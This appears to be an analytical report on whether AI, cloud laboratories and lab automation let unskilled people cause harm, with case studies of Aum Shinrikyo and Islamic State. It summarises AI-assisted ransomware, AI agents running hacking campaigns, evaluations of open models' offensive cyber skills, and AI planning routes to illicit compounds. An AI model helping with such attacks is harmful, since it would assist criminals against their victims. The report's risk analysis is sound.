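The clearest case of AI replacing a missing skill is a criminal who sold ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes the seller as having only basic coding skills. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) reports that the packages cost $400 to $1,200 on dark web forums and quotes Anthropic's judgement that the seller "appears to have been dependent on AI to develop functional malware". Anthropic thought the seller could not have built or fixed the core components without Claude.

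This is better evidence than a price series, but Anthropic inferred the seller's lack of skill from the requests it saw, and people who can program also ask for help with programming. Criminals could buy ready-made ransomware before chatbots existed, so lack of skill had already stopped being much of a barrier for the seller's customers or anyone else with $1,200.

Anthropic has also tried to compare skilled and unskilled users. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* describes its study of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The analysts matched each user's actions to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. ITPro reports that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic concluded that orchestration, the ability to have AI carry out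 and link many stages of an attack, now separates high-risk from low-risk actors, and that technical skill no longer does.

The gap between 16 and 20 is surprisingly small, but the study can't show that AI narrowed it, because there is no comparable figure for unskilled hackers before AI. Anthropic also chose accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment, which would tend to leave out beginners who tried two or three techniques and gave up. The figures also include techniques that did no damage.

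By September 2026 Anthropic had gone further, claiming that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its examples include a political hacker working with stolen access keys and several financially motivated individuals. Each ran a campaign against multiple victims that, in Anthropic's view, would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. CyberScoop highlights another case from the same report, in which a group of Chinese undergraduates ran a workshop for producing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). Anthropic says it chose these cases because they were notable and new, and that they are not typical misuse. They show that such people exist, which is all premise 3 strictly requires, but they can't be used to estimate how many there are.

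AI has changed the scale of fraud more than it has changed who commits it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korean IT workers who get remote jobs under false pretences and now use AI to do so on a larger scale. North Korea was already running this scheme before the workers used AI.

### How soon open models can do the same

Nearly all of these malware cases involved Claude, so Anthropic could cut off the people it caught. Attackers would be harder to stop if they had equally good models of their own. In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models, which attackers could run themselves, lag behind closed ones. It tested two leading open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for closed models that had performed similarly.

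One set of tests had 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a technically minded beginner to problems for a specialist with ten years' experience. In the other, a model had to break into simulated computer networks by itself. The main simulation was a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Open model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
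|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

AISI's main estimate is a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek's result on the simulated network suggests a lag longer than 4 to 7 months, because DeepSeek did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. The networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

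The open models were also cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The open models' safeguards hardly hindered AISI.

Open models can be only months behind closed ones and still be much less capable. In April 2026, AISI measured some of its largest jumps in ability ever, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat them. The Decoder reports that in a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks.

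AISI also warns that its tests covered only cyber skills and support no inference about other capabilities. The gap between open and frontier models could differ from field to field. A developer can check an exploit by running it, thousands of times a day, and train a model on what worked. Nobody can check a laboratory procedure that way, so open models could be much closer to the frontier in hacking than in chemistry. The reverse could be true if the chemistry they need is all in textbooks.

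### Drones that can see

Drone makers range from state arms industries to workshops that build them from hobby parts. A drone with a camera, a small processor and suitable software can follow a target by itself, so it relies less on its pilot and can keep following the target when someone jams its radio link.

Drone vision software evidently still has some value. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a hacking group, probably working for Russian intelligence, that stole a complete software development kit for a drone vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it. The group recovered the system's design, hardware parts list and supplier names. Russia may have wanted to copy the system, but it may equally have wanted to find weaknesses in drones used against its own forces, so the theft is only weak evidence that good drone vision is hard to obtain.

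Piloting was probably not the barrier for most lone attackers, because a hobbyist can learn in a few weekends to steer a drone by its camera feed, which is enough against an undefended crowd. On-board vision helps much more against targets protected by jammers, which mainly benefits armies and the workshops that supply them. It would also let one person launch several drones at once without recruiting other pilots. That could matter for terrorism, but the attacker would still have to obtain every drone and its payload.

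### The same people, working faster

Much of this evidence fits a less alarming explanation, in which AI helps existing criminals get more done. Anthropic accepts part of this explanation. Hackers were searching the internet for ways in, stealing data and reselling access before AI, and the company says AI has increased the scale and severity of that existing ecosystem. Several of its biggest cases involve established groups. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for large data thefts, broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In a related theft, they collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The group behind the drone theft belonged to a state espionage service and had its own skilled operators.

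For malware and fraud, the objection is probably right that most of the damage so far came from people who were already capable of it. It doesn't explain the ransomware seller or the undergraduates, but it does fit the state intelligence service, the known extortion gang and North Korea's existing workforce. More harm from people who were already capable is closer to the performance effect than to the access effect, and it can hurt victims just as much. It also poses a different policy problem, since the police already know many of the people involved.

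The objection is much weaker for sexual images. Sexual bullying in schools is old, but most of the South Korean teenagers had probably never made a fake image before, so they were not established forgers adopting a faster tool.

Better data could show how far the objection holds. If newcomers are responsible, the number of first-time offenders should rise, but if the same people are working faster, each should produce more. IWF counts images and reports, and Anthropic counts accounts, several of which may belong to one person, so neither shows how many offenders there are. Arrest and court records that gave each defendant's history and technical background would be better evidence.

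### From software to chemistry

The school cases show that when a harmful act becomes easy enough, people with weak motives commit it. This applies poorly to chemical weapons, because buying materials, finding somewhere to work and handling something poisonous take days or weeks even with good equipment, and an impulse can fade in that time.

Copying an AI model has even less of a parallel in chemistry. On one dark web forum in December 2025, IWF's analysts found 202 models that people had adapted to make abuse images, and popular threads for sharing such models attract tens of thousands of views. One skilled person can therefore supply thousands of unskilled people at almost no cost per copy. A skilled chemist could sell a poison to people who can't make it, as the ransomware seller did with code, but each sale uses up material and requires mailing a physical object.

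Failed attempts are also less of a setback in software than in chemistry. The Russian group's AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and rebuilt it until it went undetected. A program can go through that cycle many times overnight. A failed chemical procedure uses up materials that may be hard to replace, and it may injure the person attempting it.

The difference between owning a tool and renting one matters in both chemistry and AI. A remote laboratory can refuse a customer, as Anthropic can, though someone with stolen credentials could get past either for a while. A machine in someone's garage is more like a downloaded model, except that it still needs supplies.

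## Small-scale and automated chemistry

Anyone can now buy the parts for a simple laboratory robot for a few hundred dollars, and some chemical reactors fit in one hand. Chemistry tools, like software, are getting cheaper, smaller and easier to use. But the cheapest machines do the easiest parts of a chemist's work, and systems that take over some of the judgement are still rare. In *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), a working group of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) found that automated laboratories were still most common in advanced research settings but were becoming more modular, easier to buy and easier to run remotely. The group expects them to spread.

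### Small reactors and an old warning

Chemists have traditionally made substances in batches, mixing the ingredients in a vessel and emptying it when the reaction is over. In a continuous-flow reactor, pumps push the ingredients through narrow channels, where they react, and product comes out for as long as the pumps run. The smallest versions are called microreactors. An operator who wants more product can run one for longer or add more of them, instead of building a bigger vessel.

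The chemical, medical and pharmaceutical industries already use such devices, which for some reactions are more efficient and easier to control than traditional equipment, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Microfluidics Should Scare You*. They take up less space, are easier to hide, and reduce some of the skill needed to scale up from a small batch. They don't help anyone get precursors. The reactor is also only part of the cost, since it needs pumps, sensors and an instrument to check the product. The cheap paper devices that Kosal described at the National Academies workshop don't manufacture anything.

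In August 2005 Tuan Nguyen of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned in *Science* that advances in the chemical industry could weaken the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to the laboratory's announcement of the paper, *Technological advances could reduce effectiveness of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2005), he was concerned about the treaty's provisions for verification and compliance. Ralf Trapp, a specialist on the Convention, took up the subject before a review conference in 2008. His article, which became Nanowerk's *Advances in science and technology and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2008), argued that microreactors make it faster to scale up production and could leave fewer clues. Both men were writing mainly about premise 4. They feared that inspectors would miss a government's small plant, which is a different problem from a newcomer being able to build one.

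The chemical weapons expert Jonathan Tucker (2010) complained that senior American officials had almost stopped paying attention to chemical threats, and that a bipartisan commission on weapons of mass destruction had left the subject out of its 2008 report. He thought new technology could bring such threats from smaller groups as well as from states.

Twenty-one years after Nguyen's paper, no publicly documented chemical attack appears to have involved a microreactor. This is better evidence about terrorists than about governments. Attacks are public and investigators study them closely, but a state that chose small reactors because they leave fewer clues might well have avoided detection.

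Philipp Bleek and Cyrus Jabbari offer a plausible reason for the lack of cases among smaller groups. In a study summarised by Middlebury's CTEC, a terrorism research centre in California, they wrote that microreactors were still an emerging technology after more than a decade of development, and that only states with sophisticated capabilities were likely to use them for weapons. Those states could already make chemical weapons, so better reactors give almost no new actors that ability, though they may help a state hide its work. Kosal said such forecasts go wrong more generally because people who try to predict misuse concentrate on complex technologies with large effects and overlook simple ones. She pointed out that the hijackers of 11 September 2001 used mace spray as well as the better-known box cutters.

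### What a robot costs

*Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025) gives prices for several kinds of laboratory automation. The table also includes the price of a small liquid handler, a robot that moves measured amounts of liquid between containers. That price comes from *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

| Equipment | Price | What the user still has to do |
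|---|---|---|
| Jubilee, an open-hardware frame that carries different tools | $100 to $2,000 | Build it and connect it to other instruments |
| FINDUS, an open-hardware liquid handler | $400 | Build it and connect it to other instruments |
| Mass-produced general-purpose robot | from about $10,000 | Write software and fit it into a laboratory |
| Small liquid handler | $16,000 | Solve hardware problems and know the science |
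| Complete commercial system | can exceed $1 million | Less setting up, but it may be hard to adapt |

Designers of open hardware publish their plans so that anyone can build the machine. Open hardware seems to be the closest thing in chemistry to an open-weight model, but each user has to buy the parts, assemble them and get the machine working. Tobias and Wahab report that standard procedures and helpful user communities are scarce, and that only a few laboratories have built such machines.

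A $400 liquid handler mostly saves its owner from repeating the same movement hundreds of times. Tobias and Wahab note that most tasks laboratories automate are easy for people, and that repetition is usually the hard part. Somebody who wants to make one batch of one substance doesn't have that problem. In the forum post, a biology PhD student warns that people who expect automation to involve only writing code may wish they had learned to use a pipette.

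Anyone who can get a home-built robot to do useful chemistry probably already has laboratory and engineering skills, so cheap robots probably add few people to those who could use chemistry to cause harm.

The most expensive laboratory robots could become cheaper. *AI and automation*, a review from August 2025, reports that commercial models cost hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, which shuts out smaller research groups. It compares them to early scanning electron microscopes, which were expensive until manufacturers standardised and mass-produced them. A similar fall in robot prices would help small universities. It would be less worrying for security than it sounds, because few individuals own even a mass-produced electron microscope.

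### Software that plans a synthesis

Chemists often plan how to make a molecule by working backwards from it to simpler ingredients, a method called retrosynthesis. Programs trained on large collections of past reactions can now propose a sequence of steps. The OPCW group concludes that these programs lower the technical barriers to planning and shorten the time it takes.

Planning software spreads more like an AI model than the other developments in this section do. Some of it is open source and runs on the user's computer. Companies also sell it as an online service, as a package for industrial firms, or as part of an automated laboratory. The OPCW group found that some vendors make little or no effort to check who their users are.

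But a plan is only written knowledge. The software may make up for some missing tacit knowledge, but it can't supply precursors or equipment.

### Renting a laboratory

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that runs experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. The customer needs no equipment or premises and handles no chemicals, so a cloud laboratory lowers more barriers at once than any reactor or robot. Some cloud laboratories run day and night. Emerald Cloud Lab, one of the largest commercial providers, claims that a customer who makes full use of a subscription can process about five times as many samples a year as a traditional laboratory.

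Tobias and Wahab put subscriptions at around $50,000 a month or more. Equipping a private laboratory might cost $800,000, plus $80,000 a year for maintenance. On those figures, subscribing becomes more expensive than owning after about a year and a half, leaving aside staff, rent and materials. The main saving from subscribing is avoiding the initial $800,000 expense. The forum post gives a lower price for Emerald, where contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year. Some providers charge by use, which could be cheaper for a short project, but at either published price this is a service for companies and institutions.

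Estimates of the number of cloud laboratories vary widely. In April 2025 researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, identified 15 organisations. The OPCW group repeats this count but warns that public information is limited. A podcast guest later spoke of "dozens, maybe a hundred", which prompted the forum post. Its author thinks even 15 overstates the number that outsiders can use, because most of the organisations on RAND's list seem to run their laboratories for internal use. The post names three main commercial providers: Emerald, Strateos and Ginkgo Bioworks. According to Tobias and Wahab, Strateos has stopped selling public subscriptions and now builds private systems on its clients' premises. The number of general-purpose cloud laboratories available to rent is therefore probably much closer to two or three than to 15.

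Strateos also shows that access to machines can shrink, unlike access to a published AI model. One of the two major published projects in which AI directed experiments at a commercial cloud laboratory used Strateos's equipment, but a newcomer could not repeat it there today.

Most of these services are also for biology. According to the Royal Society of Biology's *What are Cloud Labs?*, Emerald's services in 2022 included sample preparation, biological tests, imaging and the synthesis of DNA and peptides (short chains of the building blocks of proteins). Strateos and a third company, Arctoris, focused largely on drug discovery. A laboratory equipped for such work can't necessarily make a given chemical, and a remote customer can't install new equipment.

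Governments want more people to have access to cloud laboratories. A bill in the US Congress would direct the National Science Foundation to set up a national network of them, chiefly to produce biological data for training AI models. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Cloud LAB Act* (2026) presents the network as a way to give researchers better instruments.

### When software chooses the experiment

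In a self-driving laboratory, software also decides what to try next. It runs an experiment, analyses the result, chooses new conditions and starts again. According to Tobias and Wahab, the first published chemistry system that could improve a reaction by itself dates from 1988. In 2007, researchers connected similar software to a flow reactor on a chip, and the software adjusted the flow rates and temperature without help.

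Tobias and Wahab describe five levels of autonomy. Most current systems are at level 3, where the machine can run whole cycles of experiments and needs people only when something unusual happens. At level 4 it can also revise the hypotheses a scientist gave it. A level 5 system would need only a general research goal, and nobody has built one.

Large institutions, including Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, IBM, Novartis and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, have built self-driving systems, but these are not the kind of equipment a person would set up in a garage. A system called Synbot, reported in 2023, measures more than nine metres by six. In another project, researchers from at least nine institutions on three continents linked five self-driving laboratories and found 21 new materials for lasers.

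Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, say that the first generation of self-driving laboratories was limited by narrow scope, instruments that don't work together and reliance on rules written by people. Investors expect the next generation to do better. Two venture capitalists, Evans and Desai (2026), report in *Self-driving labs = infrastructure, not just intelligence* that the start-up Periodic Labs raised $300 million in its first round and Lila Sciences raised $235 million. Investments this large will probably produce more capable laboratories before they produce cheap ones.

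### Which skills the machine replaces

Deskilling means that a machine takes over judgements a chemist used to make, so a person with less training can get the same result. The OPCW group thinks this is under way, because digital systems increasingly plan synthesis routes, choose reaction conditions and improve a process over many attempts. It warns that relying less on human expertise could change the signs inspectors use to recognise chemical weapons work. But the group relies on reviews of the technology, including work on synthetic biology, and cites no trial in which untrained people used an automated laboratory to make a chemical.

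Automation has advanced furthest in choosing experimental conditions. Most published work with self-driving laboratories is optimisation, in which a person sets the goal and the limits of the search and an algorithm picks each new trial. In 2020, a mobile robot ran 688 such experiments in eight days to look for better catalysts. This kind of search is much more useful to a company or state with many possibilities to compare than to a person trying to make a single known substance.

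Planning is also partly automated. Berkeley's A-Lab proposes up to five routes to each solid material its operators request, and it made 71% to 74% of the materials it attempted. A professional laboratory would be pleased with that rate, but A-Lab still failed on more than a quarter of its targets, even though specialists had designed the facility for this kind of work. A novice might not know what to do after a failure.

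Automation of the physical work is more uneven. In one system from 2022, machine learning chose the conditions, but people still had to dispense the liquids, load the vials and analyse the products. Cloud laboratories employ technicians for tasks that are too difficult or too rare to be worth automating.

Trained people are hardest to replace when equipment has to be set up or repaired. Instrument makers don't share a standard way for software to control their machines, so somebody has to write programs to connect them, and many chemists and biologists have little programming experience. Building a level 4 system from scratch takes software developers and computing specialists months or years.

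Software also interprets routine measurements, but a person has to interpret surprising ones. This is harder for customers of a cloud laboratory, because they can't easily inspect how the laboratory handled a sample or find out why an experiment failed.

Automation therefore shifts much of the skill to other people rather than removing the need for it. Someone who rents a cloud laboratory doesn't need manual skill because the provider's engineers and technicians have it, but they may notice what the customer is doing. Someone who builds a private system avoids that scrutiny but has to do the work of those engineers and technicians. Neither option currently removes both barriers for a would-be poisoner who lacks skill and needs secrecy.

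### After Coscientist and ChemCrow

Two AI agents from 2023 made it seem that this might soon change. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed one of them, Coscientist, with Emerald Cloud Lab, and based it partly on OpenAI's GPT-4. It could search the internet, plan an experiment and write it in the programming language that Emerald's laboratory uses. Learning that language is an obstacle for customers.

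Coscientist's developers also tested whether it would plan routes to illicit compounds. They concluded, in a passage that Tobias and Wahab quote, that it "significantly reduces the entry barrier for ill-intentioned low-knowledge actors". The developers based this judgement on what the software wrote and did not measure whether a novice could make anything with its help. They considered fully monitored cloud laboratories safer than machines that are only connected to the internet.

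ChemCrow gave a language model a set of specialised chemistry tools. According to *AI, agentic models and lab automation for scientific discovery*, its design lets an agent search reaction databases, propose a route, schedule equipment and refine the conditions until it reaches a target. It uses open-source tools, but Tobias and Wahab say that implementing it takes substantial computing resources and expertise.

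The same article on agentic models describes the systems of 2023 as rudimentary demonstrations. It reports that by 2024 an autonomous system had made 29 silicon-containing compounds, eight of them previously unknown. More recently, OpenAI's GPT-5 helped direct thousands of protein-making experiments at Ginkgo and cut costs by 40%. The forum post notes that Ginkgo's engineers had to adjust ingredients by hand, and that automation is best at running large numbers of similar experiments. By March 2026, the OPCW group judged that agents could coordinate several stages of design and testing and pursue a broad objective for long periods with little guidance.

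Tobias and Wahab expect cloud laboratories eventually to let customers describe a goal in ordinary language and have an AI system do the rest. No provider offered this to the public when they wrote. If one did, they argue, the only remaining barriers would be the subscription fee and the cost of materials. That may be true for an honest researcher, but a customer hiding their purpose would still have to get the request past the company that owns the machines.

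### The record a hosted laboratory keeps

A cloud laboratory gives more people access to chemistry, but it can also record who requested which experiments. Customers must submit exact instructions in advance, usually as code, and the provider can store them with the account details and the results. A chemist working alone at a bench leaves no comparable record. The OPCW group lists digital audit trails among the possible benefits of automated laboratories, but adds that they depend on how people design and run the system.

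Authorities have traditionally watched for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment. When a cloud laboratory buys these supplies, its customer may not need to, so the OPCW group warns that monitoring purchases may give only a partial picture. The better evidence is then in a private company's records, which help only if someone there can recognise a worrying request.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) treats cloud laboratories as a new kind of business that export controls don't fit well. A government can stop a company from shipping a machine abroad, but a foreign customer can use a cloud laboratory's machine remotely.

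Remote customers often want only data, though, and receive their results as a file, as *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers* describes for biological research. A poisoner needs the substance itself, so someone at the laboratory would have to pack it and ship it to an address. Data might be enough for a person who only wants to find out which of several ideas works, and the harder physical work would come later and elsewhere.

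Contract research organisations have long employed scientists to do experiments for outside customers. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* presents these organisations as a greater concern than cloud laboratories, at least for the unusual, small-scale work that misuse of biology would involve. If people could already pay an expert to do the work, a robot that does it adds fewer capable actors than it seems to.

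Tobias and Wahab judge the safety and security problems of self-driving laboratories to be "surmountable", given early action, human accountability and strong cybersecurity. The OPCW group paraphrases this as saying that the problems appear manageable. But Tobias and Wahab deliberately left out established concerns about ordinary cloud laboratories and concentrated on accidents, hackers and AI systems that depart from their instructions. Their judgment is therefore only slightly reassuring about paying customers with bad intentions. They expect commercial providers to guard against misuse better than the owners of unattended machines would, if only because a scandal could ruin the business.

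New customers currently almost always have to talk to the provider. Staff help adapt each procedure to the equipment and, according to the forum post, ask what the procedure is for. Much of this contact happens because the technology is still awkward to use. If AI agents make it easy to use, providers will have less reason to talk to customers and may have to rely on the record alone.

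## What past attackers could and could not do

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, owned its laboratory, so no provider could ask what its experiments were for. It also had millions of dollars and trained scientists, and the police mostly left it alone. Between 1993 and 1995 it made nerve agents and killed at least 22 people with them, but its plan to make them by the tonne failed. Cases like this are some of the best evidence on premise 2 because they show what still stopped people who had overcome most of the barriers.

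### What a document can't teach

Chemistry is believed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, which is skill that is hard to put into words. In *General purpose models for the chemical sciences*, Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues (2025) give examples such as knowing the subtleties of a procedure, troubleshooting, and anticipating problems because something similar happened before.

Tacit knowledge is what a beginner would still lack after reading complete, perfectly clear instructions, and each new person has to learn it at the bench. Information that is merely hard to find is different. A method in an old thesis may take weeks to track down, but anyone who gets a copy has the whole method, and a search engine can remove the difficulty for everyone at once.

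Some knowledge falls in between: people could write it down but rarely do. Alampara and colleagues mention seasonal changes in a laboratory's conditions, which can affect results but tend to come up among chemists only in private, if at all. An experienced adviser could explain that in one sentence. So part of what looks like tacit knowledge may be ordinary information that nobody has published. The size of that part limits how much any adviser, human or software, can help a novice.

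### A cult with a chemistry department

The most detailed account of Aum's weapons is *オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), the Japanese version of the second edition of a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The team held 25 interviews in Tokyo, mostly with imprisoned former leaders, some of them sentenced to death. These men had reasons to play down their part, and the head of the biological programme refused to talk. In the first edition, *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), the team concluded that the cult's factory had produced a little sarin, a nerve agent. After more interviews, it decided that the factory had produced none.

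Aum began in 1984 as a yoga school in Tokyo, and by the end of 1989 it had about 4,000 followers. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, had several people murdered before he and other members ran for parliament in February 1990. The campaign cost about $7 million, and every candidate lost. Asahara then decided that the public was not worth saving and ordered his deputies to obtain biological weapons.

The biological programme ran on and off for about five years and apparently never harmed any of its intended targets. One member fell into a tank of what was supposed to be a deadly toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning.

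The chemical programme started in 1993 and was much more successful. Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in chemistry, found what he needed in a university library and made 10 to 20 grams of sarin about a month after setting up his equipment. He says his superiors told him the sarin was for defence, so that the cult could recognise an attack on itself. They then asked him to make about 70 tonnes.

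Aum Shinrikyo built a sarin factory at its compound near Mount Fuji, where about 100 members worked. The building and its contents cost $30 million, according to a United Nations estimate that Danzig and colleagues cite. The cult's leaders declared the factory complete in September 1993, but only the earlier stages of the process ever worked properly, and all the sarin the cult used came from laboratories.

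| Sarin attack | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1993 | Leader of a rival religious group | No effect |
| December 1993 | The same man | Attackers fled, one of them badly poisoned |
| May 1994 | A lawyer who opposed the cult | He survived |
| June 1994 | Judges in the city of Matsumoto | 8 people dead, 200 injured |
| March 1995 | Tokyo subway | 13 people dead, thousands affected |

The official count of people injured in the subway attack reached 6,252, but it mainly covers people who sought compensation. Danzig and colleagues think only a few hundred suffered serious physical injuries, though some had neurological problems years later.

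The cult also used other chemicals, chiefly against individual critics and suspected enemies. Japan's Ministry of Justice lists one such attack in Osaka whose victim died of poisoning with VX, another nerve agent. Danzig and colleagues are therefore not quite right that these smaller attacks consistently failed. Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor and one of the Danzig team's main informants, lists twelve chemical attacks in all, only three of which killed anybody.

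### Why $30 million was not enough

Aum had the money and written knowledge it needed. The cult could also get materials, because it bought them through companies it controlled and Japan had no law against making poison gas. Its chemist was skilled enough to work on a laboratory scale, but its leaders could not run a large engineering project. Nakagawa blames the two men in charge of the factory, who tried to enlarge a laboratory procedure without redesigning it for industrial production.

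The cult's hierarchy made this worse. Hideo Murai, who headed its science ministry, had studied astrophysics and owed his authority to his standing with Asahara. When a subordinate warned him that the equipment for the December 1993 attack would catch fire, Murai told him to build it anyway, and it caught fire. Tsuchiya was the most capable chemist but had almost no power. His superiors had him working on hallucinogens, stimulants, explosives and other poisons while he was supposed to be making sarin.

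*Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, a study of the cult as an engineering organisation, also attributes its failures to fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership. No machine would have fixed these problems. A better reactor might have helped the cult scale up production, the step that failed, but the same managers would still have been running the factory.

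Secrecy limited the cult more than the lack of anything it could have bought. Aum could not advertise for a process engineer as a company could. It had to choose from a few trusted insiders, so it put a virologist in charge of growing bacteria. It also had no outsider who could explain why something had failed. Danzig and colleagues expect other terrorist groups to face the same trade-off between secrecy and expertise.

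This secrecy hampered both the biological and the chemical programme, so it can't explain why only one worked. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, and his colleagues think biology requires more tacit knowledge, which they compare to playing a sport or speaking a foreign language. In Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig says making a chemical weapon is a matter of following the recipe "if you're appropriately trained".

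Tsuchiya had spent years in university laboratories before he joined Aum, so he already had the tacit knowledge he needed. His success shows that an ordinary chemistry education can be enough to make small amounts, but it is weak evidence of what someone without one could do.

The low number of deaths was also partly luck. In July 1994 people living near the compound complained of a smell, and after an accident at the factory that November the police took soil samples. On 1 January 1995 the press reported that the samples contained traces of sarin production. The cult panicked and destroyed most of its stock. When it learned in March that a police raid was coming, it hurriedly made a new batch, which was about half as pure as the sarin in the Matsumoto attack. Danzig and colleagues believe the subway attack would have killed more people if the cult had kept its purer stock. Nakagawa thinks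 Aum would have achieved mass production within a few more years.

Police pressure therefore reduced the harm, even though the police had been slow and ignored many hints. Danzig and colleagues think a factory of that size would be much harder to hide today. Like Kaszeta, they think small-scale production is easier to conceal. A small laboratory also produces less odour for neighbours to notice.

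Aum also complicates estimates that multiply the number of able people by the share who want to do harm, because skill and intent can come from different people. If Tsuchiya's account is true, he was able but had no wish to kill strangers, while Asahara wished to but could not have made anything himself. Asahara found a chemist through yoga classes and university lectures. A tool that replaces a chemist would help a leader who doesn't have one.

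### A group that held a city

Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, controlled territory, so it didn't have to hide from the local police and could take what it needed instead of buying it.

Islamic State occupied the University of Mosul in June 2014 and used its laboratories, equipment and chemicals, according to *ISIL (Da'esh) Chemical and Biological Weapons Program in Iraq*, a factsheet from UNITAD, the United Nations team that investigated the group's crimes. UN News adds that the group had research teams in rural Anbar province and the city of Hawija. The programme developed at least eight toxic substances and turned two of them, neither a nerve agent, into weapons.

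The Islamic State mainly used industrial chemicals from captured stocks in the first year of its chemical weapons programme, according to Columb Strack's *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts* (Combating Terrorism Center, 2017). From July 2015 it was also firing sulfur mustard, a blistering agent that it made itself. No non-state group had previously made a banned agent and fired it in mortar bombs or rockets. Attacks peaked at eight in April 2016, and Strack found no more after the group lost Mosul in mid-2017.

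Estimates of how often Islamic State used chemicals vary because investigators set different standards of proof. Strack used local news and social media to count at least 76 attacks in Iraq and Syria, many of them not independently confirmed. UNITAD describes one attack in detail in its factsheet and says there may have been at least 12 more in Iraq. The Arms Control Association's *Islamic State Group Blamed for Chemical Attack in Syria* cites a human rights group that documented five attacks and 132 casualties in Syria.

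In the attack UNITAD describes, Islamic State fired at least 27 rockets containing sulfur mustard at Taza Khurmatu, a town south of Kirkuk, in March 2016. Two children died, and thousands of people sought treatment. The group's chemical attacks had more than 3,000 victims in total, according to the American Society of International Law's summary of UNITAD's work (ASIL). The weapons injured and terrified many people, but Strack found they were no deadlier than ordinary shells and mortar bombs.

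Skill seems to have been the main barrier. The group recruited foreigners with technical training and men who had reportedly worked in Saddam Hussein's chemical weapons programme, but Strack thinks these veterans were probably junior. He takes the lack of public evidence that the group made nerve agents as a sign that it had little expertise. But the group may instead have lacked the right precursors or been satisfied with what it had.

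| Barrier | Aum Shinrikyo | Islamic State |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Ample | Ample |
| Materials | Bought through its own companies | Captured from factories and stores |
| Chemical skill | Good in the laboratory, poor at factory scale | Low |
| Secrecy | Hidden from police, at a high cost in expertise | Less necessary while it held territory |
| What ended the programme | Police raids and arrests | Airstrikes and the loss of Mosul |

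Aum and Islamic State faced different obstacles, which makes premise 2 hard to judge as a general claim. A tool that supplied laboratory skill would have given Aum little it didn't already have. It might have helped Islamic State a great deal, because the group already had facilities, money and some of the materials. Islamic State's position was unusual, however, because very few groups control a city with a university.

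Islamic State also tried to coach attackers abroad. In July 2017 Australian police stopped two brothers in Sydney who had been planning to release a toxic gas, with instructions from a controller in Syria. The group had managed to send the brothers explosives by air for a separate plot against a passenger jet, but its chemical advice was less successful. The brothers had obtained some of the materials but were reportedly "a mile and a half away" from a working device when police stepped in. Conditions were favourable for remote coaching, since the adviser wanted the brothers to succeed and could answer their questions. However, this is only one case, and police ended it before anyone could see whether the brothers would have improved.

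### Why drug makers multiplied

Many people with very little money have made synthetic drugs, which is odd if a lack of skill and the need for secrecy held back a cult with $30 million. People have cooked methamphetamine in kitchens and sheds, often with no training in chemistry. They too need precursors, equipment and secrecy, and they risk poisoning themselves or starting a fire. Difficult, illegal chemistry can therefore spread to thousands of small producers.

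The most obvious difference between drug producers and terrorist groups is profit. The CBRNE-Terrorism Newsletter (2012) puts the world market for amphetamine-type stimulants at $63 billion a year for about 500 tonnes, or roughly $126 a gram. It also reports enormous growth in these drugs in 2008 and 2009, when production of coca, cannabis and opium poppies fell overall. These figures are rough, and they measure sales rather than the number of producers, so large criminal organisations may account for most of the market. But at close to that price, a producer can afford many failures and can hire someone who already knows how to do the work. A terrorist group has to raise its money elsewhere because its attacks don't bring in income, and a successful attack usually draws the police.

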